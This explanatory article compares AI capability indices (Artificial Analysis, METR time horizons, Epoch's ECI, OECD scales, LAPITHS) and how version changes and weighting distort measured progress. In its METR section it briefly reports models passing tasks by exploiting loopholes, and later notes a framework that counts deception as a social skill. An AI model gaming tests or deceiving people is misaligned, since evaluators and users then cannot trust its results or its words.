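Leading models already did very well on the three dropped tests, but the new ones were still hard for them. The old and new scores below come from Aigazine's *AI model index shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 leading* and The Decoder.

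| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 | −23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 | −25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | −21 |

The models were the same before and after, so the new tests and weights caused the drop in scores. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* describes the drop as a recalibration to leave room for future improvement. The ranking also changed, with Claude Opus 4.5 moving ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

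Comparing scores across the two versions misrepresents progress. By the end of May, GPT-5.5 had reached 60 on version 4.0, according to a copy of the ranking in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*. That was 10 points above GPT-5.2's score on the same version, but 13 points below GPT-5.2's old score of 73.

Scores can't be converted between versions by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1 of its index, which dropped a saturated instruction-following test, upgraded three other tests and changed the weights. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 61 to 56 and GPT-5.5 from 60 to 55, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell further, from 57 to 46. Its gap to Opus 4.8 grew from 4 points to 10, though neither model had changed.

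### One pair of models, three different gains

The clearest case came in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis changed its index twice within days of GPT-6 Astra's launch. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* shows that Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1, level with GPT-5.6 Sol. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2, on which Astra was 4 points ahead of Sol. It soon released version 4.3, on which Astra scored 53 and Sol 47.

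| Version | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 61 | 61 | 0 |
| 4.2 | – | – | 4 |
| 4.3 | 47 | 53 | 6 |

Astra's latest score is 8 points lower than Sol's old one, but the two scores come from different versions of the test. When both models take the same version, Astra ties Sol on version 4.1.1 and scores 6 points higher on version 4.3.

Multiplying each difference in test scores by the test's weight gives that test's contribution to the index and shows where most of the 6 points come from. The test results in this table are from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and the announcement of version 4.3.

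| Test in version 4.3 | Weight | Astra's lead over Sol | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding hallucinations | 5% | 41 percentage points | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, long tasks on a computer's command line | 10% | 19 percentage points | 1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase, office projects lasting several weeks | 15% | About 90 Elo points | 0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA, routine work across business apps | 5% | 9 percentage points | 0.4 |
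| GDP.pdf, questions about long documents | 10% | 4 percentage points | 0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 4 percentage points | 0.4 |

Elo points, best known from chess, rate competitors by their results against each other. The table uses the firm's current conversion, in which 2,000 Elo points cover the test's full range. The six contributions add up to 5.9, so the other five tests together make almost no difference.

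Four of the six, worth about 3.4 points, come from tests that Artificial Analysis added or upgraded in September. The firm also halved the weight of GDPval-AA, on which Astra did worse than Sol. Astra is better at long command-line tasks and more reliable on facts, but an employer whose work resembled GDPval-AA's tasks might have had good reason to stay with Sol. Whether the new generation is 0 or 6 points better depends on how much weight each kind of work gets.

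Artificial Analysis gives reasonable grounds for the changes. The firm had planned them for months and held back updates to keep the index stable during earlier launches. With the changes, the share of the index that uses private questions or answers also rose from 20% to 45%, which makes it harder for companies to train their models on the tests.

Revising the grading has a much smaller effect than replacing the tests. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that grade some answers and updated one test. These changes raised scores slightly and left the ranking largely the same.

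Version 5.0 followed in October and 5.0.1 in November. Of the ten tests in January's version 4.0, only AA-Omniscience remains in nearly its original form, and three others remain in newer or harder editions. GDPval-AA was new in January, had the largest weight in June and had been dropped by October.

Frequent changes also leave gaps in the record, because older models have no score on the new tests until someone reruns them. Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model designs, found Artificial Analysis pages for 87 models in the gallery, as described in *AA Intelligence Index*. Of these, only 15 had a score on version 5.0 by 2 November. Raschka stores the scores from each version separately.

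The Intelligence Index is therefore good for comparing two model generations on the same version of the index, as long as the reader cares about roughly the mix of work it tests. It can't show a trend over several years. Artificial Analysis seems to agree, because the charts of progress over time in its *AI Trends* use a separate Progress Index, which is based on item response theory instead of a weighted average.

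### METR: progress in hours of human work

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish it in minutes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks in software engineering and research. The tasks range from ones that take a person a few seconds to ones that take many hours. METR records which tasks a model completes, and then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The curve can be written as

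chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and k = 1, the curve gives these values:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
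| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

The unit is appealing because people understand an hour of work better than a point on an index. It also has no maximum, so METR can add longer tasks without restarting the scale. But two one-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system, so a model's horizon still depends on which tasks METR chooses.

### What happened when METR enlarged its suite

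METR tested this dependence in January 2026, when it revised its task suite and reran many of the old models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 73 added tasks, 15 removed and 53 updated, which brought the suite to 228 tasks. The number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. Most removals and corrections dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors, or tasks that a model could pass by exploiting a loophole.

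The table gives time horizons in minutes, with METR's 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
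| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The revision lowered the estimated horizons of the older models and raised those of the newer models, so the measured gain between generations grew. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as the original GPT-4's on version 1.0 and about 61 times as long on version 1.1, although neither model had changed.

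The new estimates mostly fall within the old ranges, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because METR's ranges allow for drawing a completely different set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in the new suite come from the old one. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. METR considers the new suite better overall and accepts that the suite measures something slightly different.

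METR also changed its harness, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a widely used program developed by the UK AI Security Institute. Unusually, it tested some models with each combination of tasks and software, so the two effects can be separated. These are the horizons for OpenAI's o3, in minutes:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

The new software shortened o3's horizon by 17% with the old tasks but made almost no difference with the new ones. METR concludes that most of the changes between versions come from the tasks and from chance, and only a fairly small share from the software. The estimates for o3 are too uncertain to show whether the software mattered more with the old tasks.

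### Has progress become faster?

Many people use the time horizon to judge the speed of progress, usually by how long the best models' horizon takes to double.

| Period | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't rerun the models from before 2023, so the first row for version 1.1 uses their old estimates. For the period from 2023 on, the revision raises estimated growth from about 4.6 times a year to about 6.9 times a year. Someone who followed only the headline figures might have concluded that AI progress sped up in January 2026.

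The trend within each version is better evidence of an acceleration. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* compares recent growth of about tenfold a year with about threefold before 2024. The old suite already showed roughly tenfold growth a year since 2024, so the new tasks didn't create the acceleration. They did make it look larger, with a doubling time of 89 days, or growth of about 17 times a year. But the period since 2024 is short, and a few models can change the trend a lot.

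### Saturation comes back as uncertainty

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but the suite can still run out of tasks that are hard enough, which widens the range around the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of that range was 4.4 times the estimate on version 1.0 of the suite and 2.3 times on version 1.1, which had more long tasks.

Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks and the suite contains few longer ones. METR then has to estimate k, which sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is 6.3 hours if k is 1.2, 8 hours if k is 1, and 11.3 hours if k is 0.8, so a small difference in k can almost double the result.

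The few long tasks also strongly affect a model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* argues that succeeding on several of them, through luck or training on similar tasks, can make a model's horizon much longer. In version 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. If people would need six hours for a task listed at ten, a model that completes it gets too much credit.

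In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the regularisation it used for curve fitting. Regularisation keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape when there is little data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones, and warns that the results depend more on modelling choices as the suite saturates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still lists version 1.1 as current.

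Despite these problems, METR's index supports the conclusion that GPT-5 can complete far longer software and research tasks than GPT-4. Even if the correction had shortened GPT-5's horizon by the full 20% and left GPT-4's unchanged, GPT-5's would still be about 49 times as long. The index isn't precise enough to support an exact multiple, and a difference of 10% or 20% between two recent models means very little.

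### Epoch: linking old and new tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks. Epoch can add a benchmark without restarting the scale, because it estimates each one's difficulty from the scores of the models tested on it. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with researchers from Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

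The method uses the same kind of curve that Burnell and colleagues suggest for combining tasks within a faculty, but with a whole benchmark in place of a single task. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is now the model's ability, b the benchmark's difficulty, and a its slope, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. As before, a score of 50% means that ability equals difficulty.

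Two of Epoch's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML tests machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI uses coloured-grid puzzles. Epoch gives the expected scores for abilities of 140 and 150, and the expected scores for other abilities come from the same formula.

| Ability | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
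| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

A rise in ability from 140 to 150 adds 47 points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML, so a company could more than double the gain it reports for the same model by choosing ARC-AGI. From 160 to 170, WeirdML scores rise more because ARC-AGI is nearly saturated.

### A worked example of linking

Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark and a new model took only a hard one. Two other models, here called bridges, took both. Epoch fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the bridges have those scores in this example.

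| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | Not tested | Unknown |
| Bridge 1 | 50% | 5% | 130 |
| Bridge 2 | 88% | 50% | 150 |
| New | Not tested | 73% | Unknown |

Rearranging Epoch's formula makes the calculation easier. If p is the score, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

The left side is called the log-odds. It is 0 for a score of 50%, positive for higher scores and negative for lower ones.

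1. On the easy benchmark, Bridge 1 scores 50%, so the difficulty is 130. Bridge 2's score of 88% has log-odds of about 2.0. Its ability is 20 points higher, so the slope is 2.0/20 = 0.10.
2. On the hard benchmark, Bridge 2 scores 50%, so the difficulty is 150. Bridge 1's score of 5% has log-odds of about −2.9, so the slope is 2.9/20, or about 0.15.
3. The old model's 27% has log-odds of about −1.0. Dividing by the easy benchmark's slope puts it 10 points below 130, at 120.
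4. The new model's 73% has log-odds of about 1.0. Dividing by the hard benchmark's slope puts it about 7 points above 150, at 157.

The new model is 37 points ahead of the old one, although they have no test in common. The curves also predict that if someone ran the missing tests, the new model would score about 94% on the easy benchmark and the old model about 1% on the hard one.

Linking is less reliable when a score is close to 0% or 100%. If the new model had scored 95% on the hard benchmark, its estimated ability would be about 170. That estimate would fall to 165 if Bridge 1 had scored 2% on the same benchmark instead of 5%, and rise to 174 if Bridge 1 had scored 8%. A few lucky or unlucky answers by an older model would therefore change the new model's estimated ability by several points.

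Epoch fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using many more models and benchmarks, so no single bridge has this much influence. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after adjustment. It also gives each result a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the assumptions are right.

### GPT-4 and its successors on Epoch's scale

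These values from Epoch AI use data from 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
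| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

GPT-5 is about 24 points above GPT-4 (range 20 to 29), and Claude Fable 5 is another 12.5 points above GPT-5 (range 9 to 16). By mid-2026, models had thus made about half the earlier gain in about a third of the time. Epoch finds the same acceleration in its trend lines. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

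The three models from the summer of 2026 are too close to rank because their ranges overlap almost completely. GPT-5 has no range only because Epoch uses it to define the scale. GPT-5.1, a very similar model, has a range about 2 points wide, while GPT-4's is about 9 points wide. The benchmarks that suit GPT-4 are too easy for recent models, and the new ones are too hard for GPT-4, so Epoch has to connect them through the model generations in between.

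A model's ECI can change without any new test of that model, because Epoch recalculates the whole scale when it adds data. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an ECI of 166 and its predecessor, Sol, an ECI of 162, whereas Sol had 161 in the data of 1 September. Astra's 4-point gain over Sol is about a third of the distance between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. It falls between the gains of 0 and 6 on the versions of the Artificial Analysis index, although the two scales use different units.

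### The limits of linking

Linking assumes that one main ability explains most of the differences between models. Lee's figures show where this assumption fails. Epoch calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale as its general index.

| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

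Astra does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 170, but less well at software engineering than is typical for its general score. It is ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but behind it in software, so adding several programming benchmarks to the index could reverse their order. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is very capable in its field.

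The assumption is even weaker for comparisons with people, because some of the tests that are hardest for AI models are easy for people. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore extends the index to give each test-taker four abilities instead of one. This version fits systems with uneven abilities better, but it needs more data and doesn't produce a single ranking.

Linking also depends on having enough models in common. If neither bridge in the worked example had taken the hard benchmark, nothing would connect the hard benchmark to the easy one, and the new model could be any distance from the old one. Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch AI's index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Too few results connect these to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

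The missing results aren't random, either, because a company may publish only the tests on which its model did well. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent rankings, which publish bad scores as well as good ones. The formula has no term for the harness, so a model tested with a better harness than its rivals looks more capable than it is by comparison.

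Finally, the index can't measure anything its benchmarks leave out. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the scale comes entirely from comparing results on its component benchmarks. A model that gained the ability to remember its users for months would not score higher if no benchmark tested for it. If companies train specifically for the tests Epoch includes, the index will overstate their models' general ability, and linking will spread the error by making those tests look easier than they are.

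Within these limits, the ECI shows that models have improved by a large amount across many public benchmarks, even when an old model and a new one share few useful tests. The other two indexes can't support that conclusion. The ECI is less informative about any particular skill, and a difference of a point or two is too small to interpret.

### Straight lines and doublings

Scores on Epoch's scale rise roughly linearly while METR's time horizon grows exponentially, so the two charts can give opposite impressions of the same models. *General capability and capabilities generally* points out that if capability is proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all the progress before Opus 4.5. On Epoch's scale, the same step was 5 points, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

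These results are less contradictory than they look. When Epoch launched the ECI, it found that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's horizon. Each doubling adds an amount equal to the entire previous horizon, so a steady rise in the ECI would appear as a straight line on one chart while the horizon would appear as a steep curve on the other.

The number of ECI points per doubling of the time horizon depends on METR's tasks. At 5 points per doubling, the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 correspond to 4.8 doublings, or a horizon about 27 times as long. This is close to the 26 times measured on METR's old suite. On the new suite, GPT-5's horizon is 61 times as long as GPT-4's, or 5.9 doublings, so each doubling corresponds to only about 4 points.

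Epoch assumes that 10 points are the same amount of progress anywhere on its scale. This assumption comes from the shape of its curve, and no experiment has shown that the step from 140 to 150 is as large as the step from 100 to 110. Hours of human work have a clearer meaning, but a longer horizon isn't proportionally more useful to everyone. Going from one hour to two mostly makes success more likely for someone whose tasks all take ten minutes, while it raises the chance of success from about a third to a half for someone who wants to delegate a two-hour task.

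## Which capabilities the frameworks leave out

As with Epoch's index, abilities that the other frameworks don't test have no effect on their scores. Learning to fold laundry doesn't raise a system's AGI Score, and getting better at working in a team doesn't raise its ARC-AGI-3 score. Two more frameworks, one from an intergovernmental body and one from Italian researchers, cover some of what the others omit, including physical ability.

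### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The OECD developed them over five years with more than 50 outside experts so that governments could compare AI with the human abilities that jobs require.

There are nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and a system at level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. To reach a level, AI has to show most of the abilities described there, consistently and reliably. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings for the best systems of November 2024:

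| Scale | Level | What held the systems back |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak analytical reasoning, hallucinations, no learning during use |
| Social interaction | 2 | Chatbots had no body and limited social perception; robots were poor at solving problems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Language models were too brittle |
| Creativity | 3 | Language models stayed close to existing human work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Trouble with unfamiliar information and with judging their own knowledge |
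| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No gradual learning from contact with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Trouble with large changes in lighting or in the objects shown |
| Manipulation | 2 | Trouble with cluttered or changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Unreliable at tasks with several steps and at working with people |

The ratings describe the state of the art across AI systems, and no single system achieved all nine. Creativity is rated level 3 because of AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising strategies, while language models were typically at level 2. In social interaction, GPT-4o reached level 2 through its memory of earlier exchanges, and Sony's robot dog AIBO reached it through its body and basic perception. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* suggests level 5 on every scale as a possible benchmark for AGI, but under the present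 rules nine separate systems could together meet that benchmark.

The same level doesn't represent the same degree of ability on every scale. On the knowledge scale, hallucinations disappear only at level 5, while on the metacognition scale a system can evaluate knowledge critically at level 3. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. So the table doesn't show that AI was better at vision than at problem solving.

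The ratings are two years old, and some are probably too low. The experts judged OpenAI's first reasoning model too brittle for level 3 in problem solving, long before any model solved the games in ARC-AGI-3. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, but a June 2026 copy of its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, lists no revised ratings. The main addition is a measure that applies the scales to occupations.

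### LAPITHS: half the score for the body

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) present LAPITHS, a framework for assessing whether a system works the way a human mind does, rather than how close it is to AGI. But one part of it is a generality score that, like the AGI Score, draws on CHC theory. They apply it to Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million decisions people made in psychology experiments.

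The generality score covers five domains. Four are cognitive: quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning, visual processing and language. The fifth combines sensory and motor abilities. A system gets 1 for a domain it covers, 0.5 for one it partly covers and 0 for one it doesn't. Then

generality = ½ × (average of the four cognitive domains) + ½ × (sensorimotor score)

Da Pelo and colleagues treat the physical domain separately because psychological evidence suggests that having a body is central to human thought. They cover memory and speed in another part of the framework, which compares a system's accuracy, errors and response times with people's.

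Centaur works only with text. It gets 1 for quantitative knowledge, reasoning and language and 0 for vision, so its cognitive average is 0.75. It gets 0 for the physical domain. Its generality therefore depends heavily on how much the physical domain counts:

| Weight of the physical domain | Calculation | Centaur's generality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| One fifth, like each of the others | 0.8 × 0.75 | 0.60 |
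| One half, as in LAPITHS | 0.5 × 0.75 | 0.375 |

Da Pelo and colleagues report the last figure, as 0.37, but describe Centaur's generality as high, which fits 0.75 much better.

Under this rule, a system without a body can't score above 0.5, however good it is at everything else. Partial physical ability is worth 0.25, as much as complete mastery of mathematics and language together. This gives physical ability too much weight for a general measure of intelligence, because a person paralysed from the neck down would lose a large part of the score. The rule also counts vision twice, because visual processing has its own domain and is also included in the sensorimotor domain.

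The same calculation works for the AGI Score if we assume GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero on physical ability. The AGI Score already covers two of CHC theory's sensory and motor abilities, vision and hearing. The third row adds the other four: smell, touch, awareness of the body's movements, and motor skill.

| How physical ability counts | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
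| Not at all, as published | 27.0% | 57.0% | 30.0 |
| As one of 11 equal abilities | 24.5% | 51.8% | 27.3 |
| As four of 14 equal abilities | 19.3% | 40.7% | 21.4 |
| As half of the total | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 |

GPT-5's score is about 2.1 times GPT-4's in every row. Leaving out an ability that both systems lack makes them look closer to the goal but doesn't change which one is ahead. The order can change when only one system has the omitted ability. A robot that partly covers all five LAPITHS domains scores 0.5 with or without the physical half, but including that half lowers Centaur's score from 0.75 to 0.375, which puts the robot ahead.

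### What each framework covers

| Capability | AGI Score | DeepMind's ten faculties | ARC-AGI-3 | OECD indicators | LAPITHS generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement and touch | Only moving a mouse pointer, 1 point | Motor control, but little on touch | No | Two of nine scales | Half the score |
| Social ability | Theory of mind, 2 points, and parts of other tests | One faculty | No | One scale | No |
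| Self-monitoring | Partly, through avoiding hallucinations, 4 points | One faculty | Only indirectly | One scale | No |
| Learning on the job | Memory storage, 10 points | One faculty, plus memory | Within a single game | Part of one scale | No |
| Creativity | Partly, through listing ideas and making images | Partly, through flexible thinking | No | One scale | No |
| Reliability over long work | Recall after two days; planning, 1 point | Sustained attention, planning and keeping to a goal | Games of up to hundreds of moves | Reliability at every level; multi-step tasks for robots | No |
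| Cooperation with others | No | Cooperation and negotiation | No | Robots working with people | No |
| Languages and cultures beyond English-speaking ones | No | One language is enough; others count as knowledge | The games use no language | Part of the language scale | Not specified |
| Economic usefulness | No | No, but recommends separate tests | No | Through a comparison with occupations | No |

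DeepMind's list covers the broadest range of mental abilities, but it is still mostly a plan for tests. ARC-AGI-3 covers few of them but has results for many models. The table lists the capabilities each framework includes, even if no one has measured them well.

Some of the gaps are deliberate and reasonable. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of a machine's sensors and motors. They exclude specialised, economically valuable know-how because their standard is one educated adult, who doesn't have the combined skills of a workforce. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks.

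Mental and physical abilities aren't always easy to separate, though. One of the framework's visual reasoning questions is which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, and a system can answer it correctly without being able to physically close one.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on English is a limitation and suggest that others could fix it. Until someone does, a model could get full marks for reading and writing while making frequent mistakes in Swahili. Burnell and colleagues consider one language enough to show that a system understands language. They count the ability to learn another language under learning, and the number of languages a system knows under memory. That makes sense for a measure of general ability, but a school in Nairobi couldn't rely on it to decide which model to buy.

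Other abilities are missing or thinly covered because researchers lack a good way to test them. Burnell and colleagues decided against making creativity a faculty. People usually call an idea creative if it is both new and good, but they disagree about what is good, especially when the idea is very unusual. They therefore test abilities that contribute to creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking. The OECD has no formal test of creativity or social interaction either, so it relies on expert judgment to rate both, which is weaker evidence. The OECD also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but left it out of the 2025 release.

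A framework can also include an ability but give it so little weight that a complete failure barely lowers the score. In the AGI Score, planning and adaptation are worth 1 point each, while the fluency tasks, which include listing palindromes and uses for a pencil, are worth 6 points. A system that couldn't plan at all could score 99%, although Burnell and colleagues expect it to struggle with any long task.

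Social ability has a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that it appears in several places: empathy in the commonsense questions, facial expressions in image captioning, and theory of mind in reasoning. These test whether a system understands people, but not whether it can settle a disagreement or share work with a colleague.

Burnell and colleagues list cooperation and negotiation but leave out what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, which they call its propensities and want tested separately. A system may be able to cooperate and still take reckless risks at the expense of those it works with. Their list of social skills also includes deception and persuasion, which they admit could be harmful. Under a literal reading of the framework, a system could move closer to AGI by getting better at deceiving people.

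### Is a list of human abilities right for machines?

Deception is on the list because people can do it, but two papers question whether human abilities should define the goal at all. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition focused only on people can't claim to be general, and suggests that it may be popular because of an "urge for self-flattery". It cites a 2007 work in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter preferred the term "universal intelligence" because they found human intelligence "far too limited". Legg later co-wrote both Google DeepMind frameworks, which measure AI systems against people. *The Relativity of AGI* argues that people don't meet any formal definition of generality, since they routinely fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as arithmetic with very large numbers.

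A list of human abilities can miss abilities that matter in machines, such as the laser sensing and direct image generation that Burnell and colleagues mention. The OECD says its scales still need to account for groups of AI systems working together.

A list of human abilities can also include some that a machine doesn't need. A system that works only in writing can be very useful without any sense of rhythm. Burnell and colleagues allow for this in principle, noting that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. The AGI Score makes no such allowance, so even a deaf person who is brilliant at everything else would lose about 10 points, mostly for speech recognition and other listening tasks.

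Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. This is a good reason to start from human abilities. Psychologists have also studied these abilities for more than a century, and testers can give people and machines the same tasks. The OECD adds that human abilities change slowly, so the scale stays stable while AI improves.

A single example of general intelligence, such as human intelligence, can show only that a set of abilities is sufficient, not that each one is necessary. Evidence about necessity has to come from cases where an ability is missing, and people who are deaf or paralysed show that general intelligence doesn't depend on hearing or movement. The human example therefore supports using human abilities as a checklist of things to test, but it gives much less support to requiring a system to have all of them, or to any particular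 weights.

A machine may also pass a human test in a different way than people do. Centaur's developers treated its success at predicting human choices as a sign that it resembles a human mind. Da Pelo and colleagues tested that inference with one of the experiments, in which people choose a rocket, land on one of two planets and then pick an alien who may have treasure. They gave five ordinary language models background information about the task, without training them on human decisions. The best of the five had a prediction error of 0.54, compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.69 for random guessing.

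The comparison is rough, because the researchers estimated the five models' errors differently from Centaur's. The result also depended on the models being able to look up the reward for the current trial. When the researchers removed it, the best model's error rose to 0.67, close to guessing. Still, the warning applies to any test designed for humans. A person who does well at sorting cards when the rules change can probably cope with changing rules elsewhere. If a model passes by some other method, its result may be little evidence of any ability beyond card sorting.

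### Do the scores predict real work?

Someone choosing a system for a job can partly set aside the argument about lists of human capabilities and check whether higher-scoring systems do better work. There is some indirect evidence on this from 2025 and 2026.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, designed by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The quality of the best models' finished work was approaching that of the experts. The paper came out in October 2025, the same month that GPT-5 received its 57% and its zero for memory storage. This suggests that a missing ability matters less when each task comes with the background it requires, and the models did produce better results when given more context.

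*Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests AI systems on whole freelance projects. It contrasts the remote labor market, which combines the skills of many specialists, with the single well-educated person described by the AGI Score. A system could therefore match that person on every test and still fail as an architect or an animator.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) gives the clearest sign that academic tests and work tests measure different things. It analyses results from 421 model configurations, adjusting for date because newer models tend to do better at everything. It finds three groups of tests: realistic work with many steps, academic knowledge, and physics and hard reasoning. Within each group, results rise and fall together. Each test has a loading on each group, which is close to 1 if its results follow the group closely and close to 0 if they don't.

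| Group | Loading of GDPval |
|---|---|
| Realistic work | 0.84 |
| Academic knowledge | 0.13 |
| Physics and hard reasoning | −0.04 |

All four economic benchmarks in the analysis had their highest loading on realistic work. If this pattern holds more widely, gains in the AGI Score's knowledge and mathematics sections are weak evidence of gains at work. But the groups may partly reflect the tests' format, since the academic tests are marked on single answers and the others involve many steps, tools or human preferences. The paper also reports that its structural and predictive analyses give conflicting results for the economic benchmarks, so the grouping alone doesn't show how well those benchmarks measure useful ability.

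Tests designed around particular jobs seem to predict performance on work tasks somewhat better than general tests do. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares automatically generated tests for each occupation with GDPval results for the same occupations. The average rank correlation was 0.67, so one ranking accounts for a little under half of the variation in the other. The occupation tests usually matched or beat existing general benchmarks, though only seven of nine results were statistically significant. GDPval is itself a test, so these results don't show how well the occupation tests predict performance in an actual office.

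General benchmarks have known weaknesses as predictors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the tests behind Epoch's index often lack realism, probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and use conditions that differ from those of real products. GPT-6 Astra far outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 games but did worse on a set of workplace tasks. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that a large gain at learning new games need not bring a gain at office work.

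The OECD approaches the question from the side of the jobs. Its 2026 exposure measure, described by the OECD as a guide to possible effects over the next 5 to 10 years, compares the AI ratings on the nine scales with what each occupation requires. A smaller gap means that AI is closer to having the abilities for the job. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative work has the smallest gap. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives figures for several other groups:

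| Occupation group | Gap |
|---|---|
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal work | 5.8 |
| Teaching | 5.8 |
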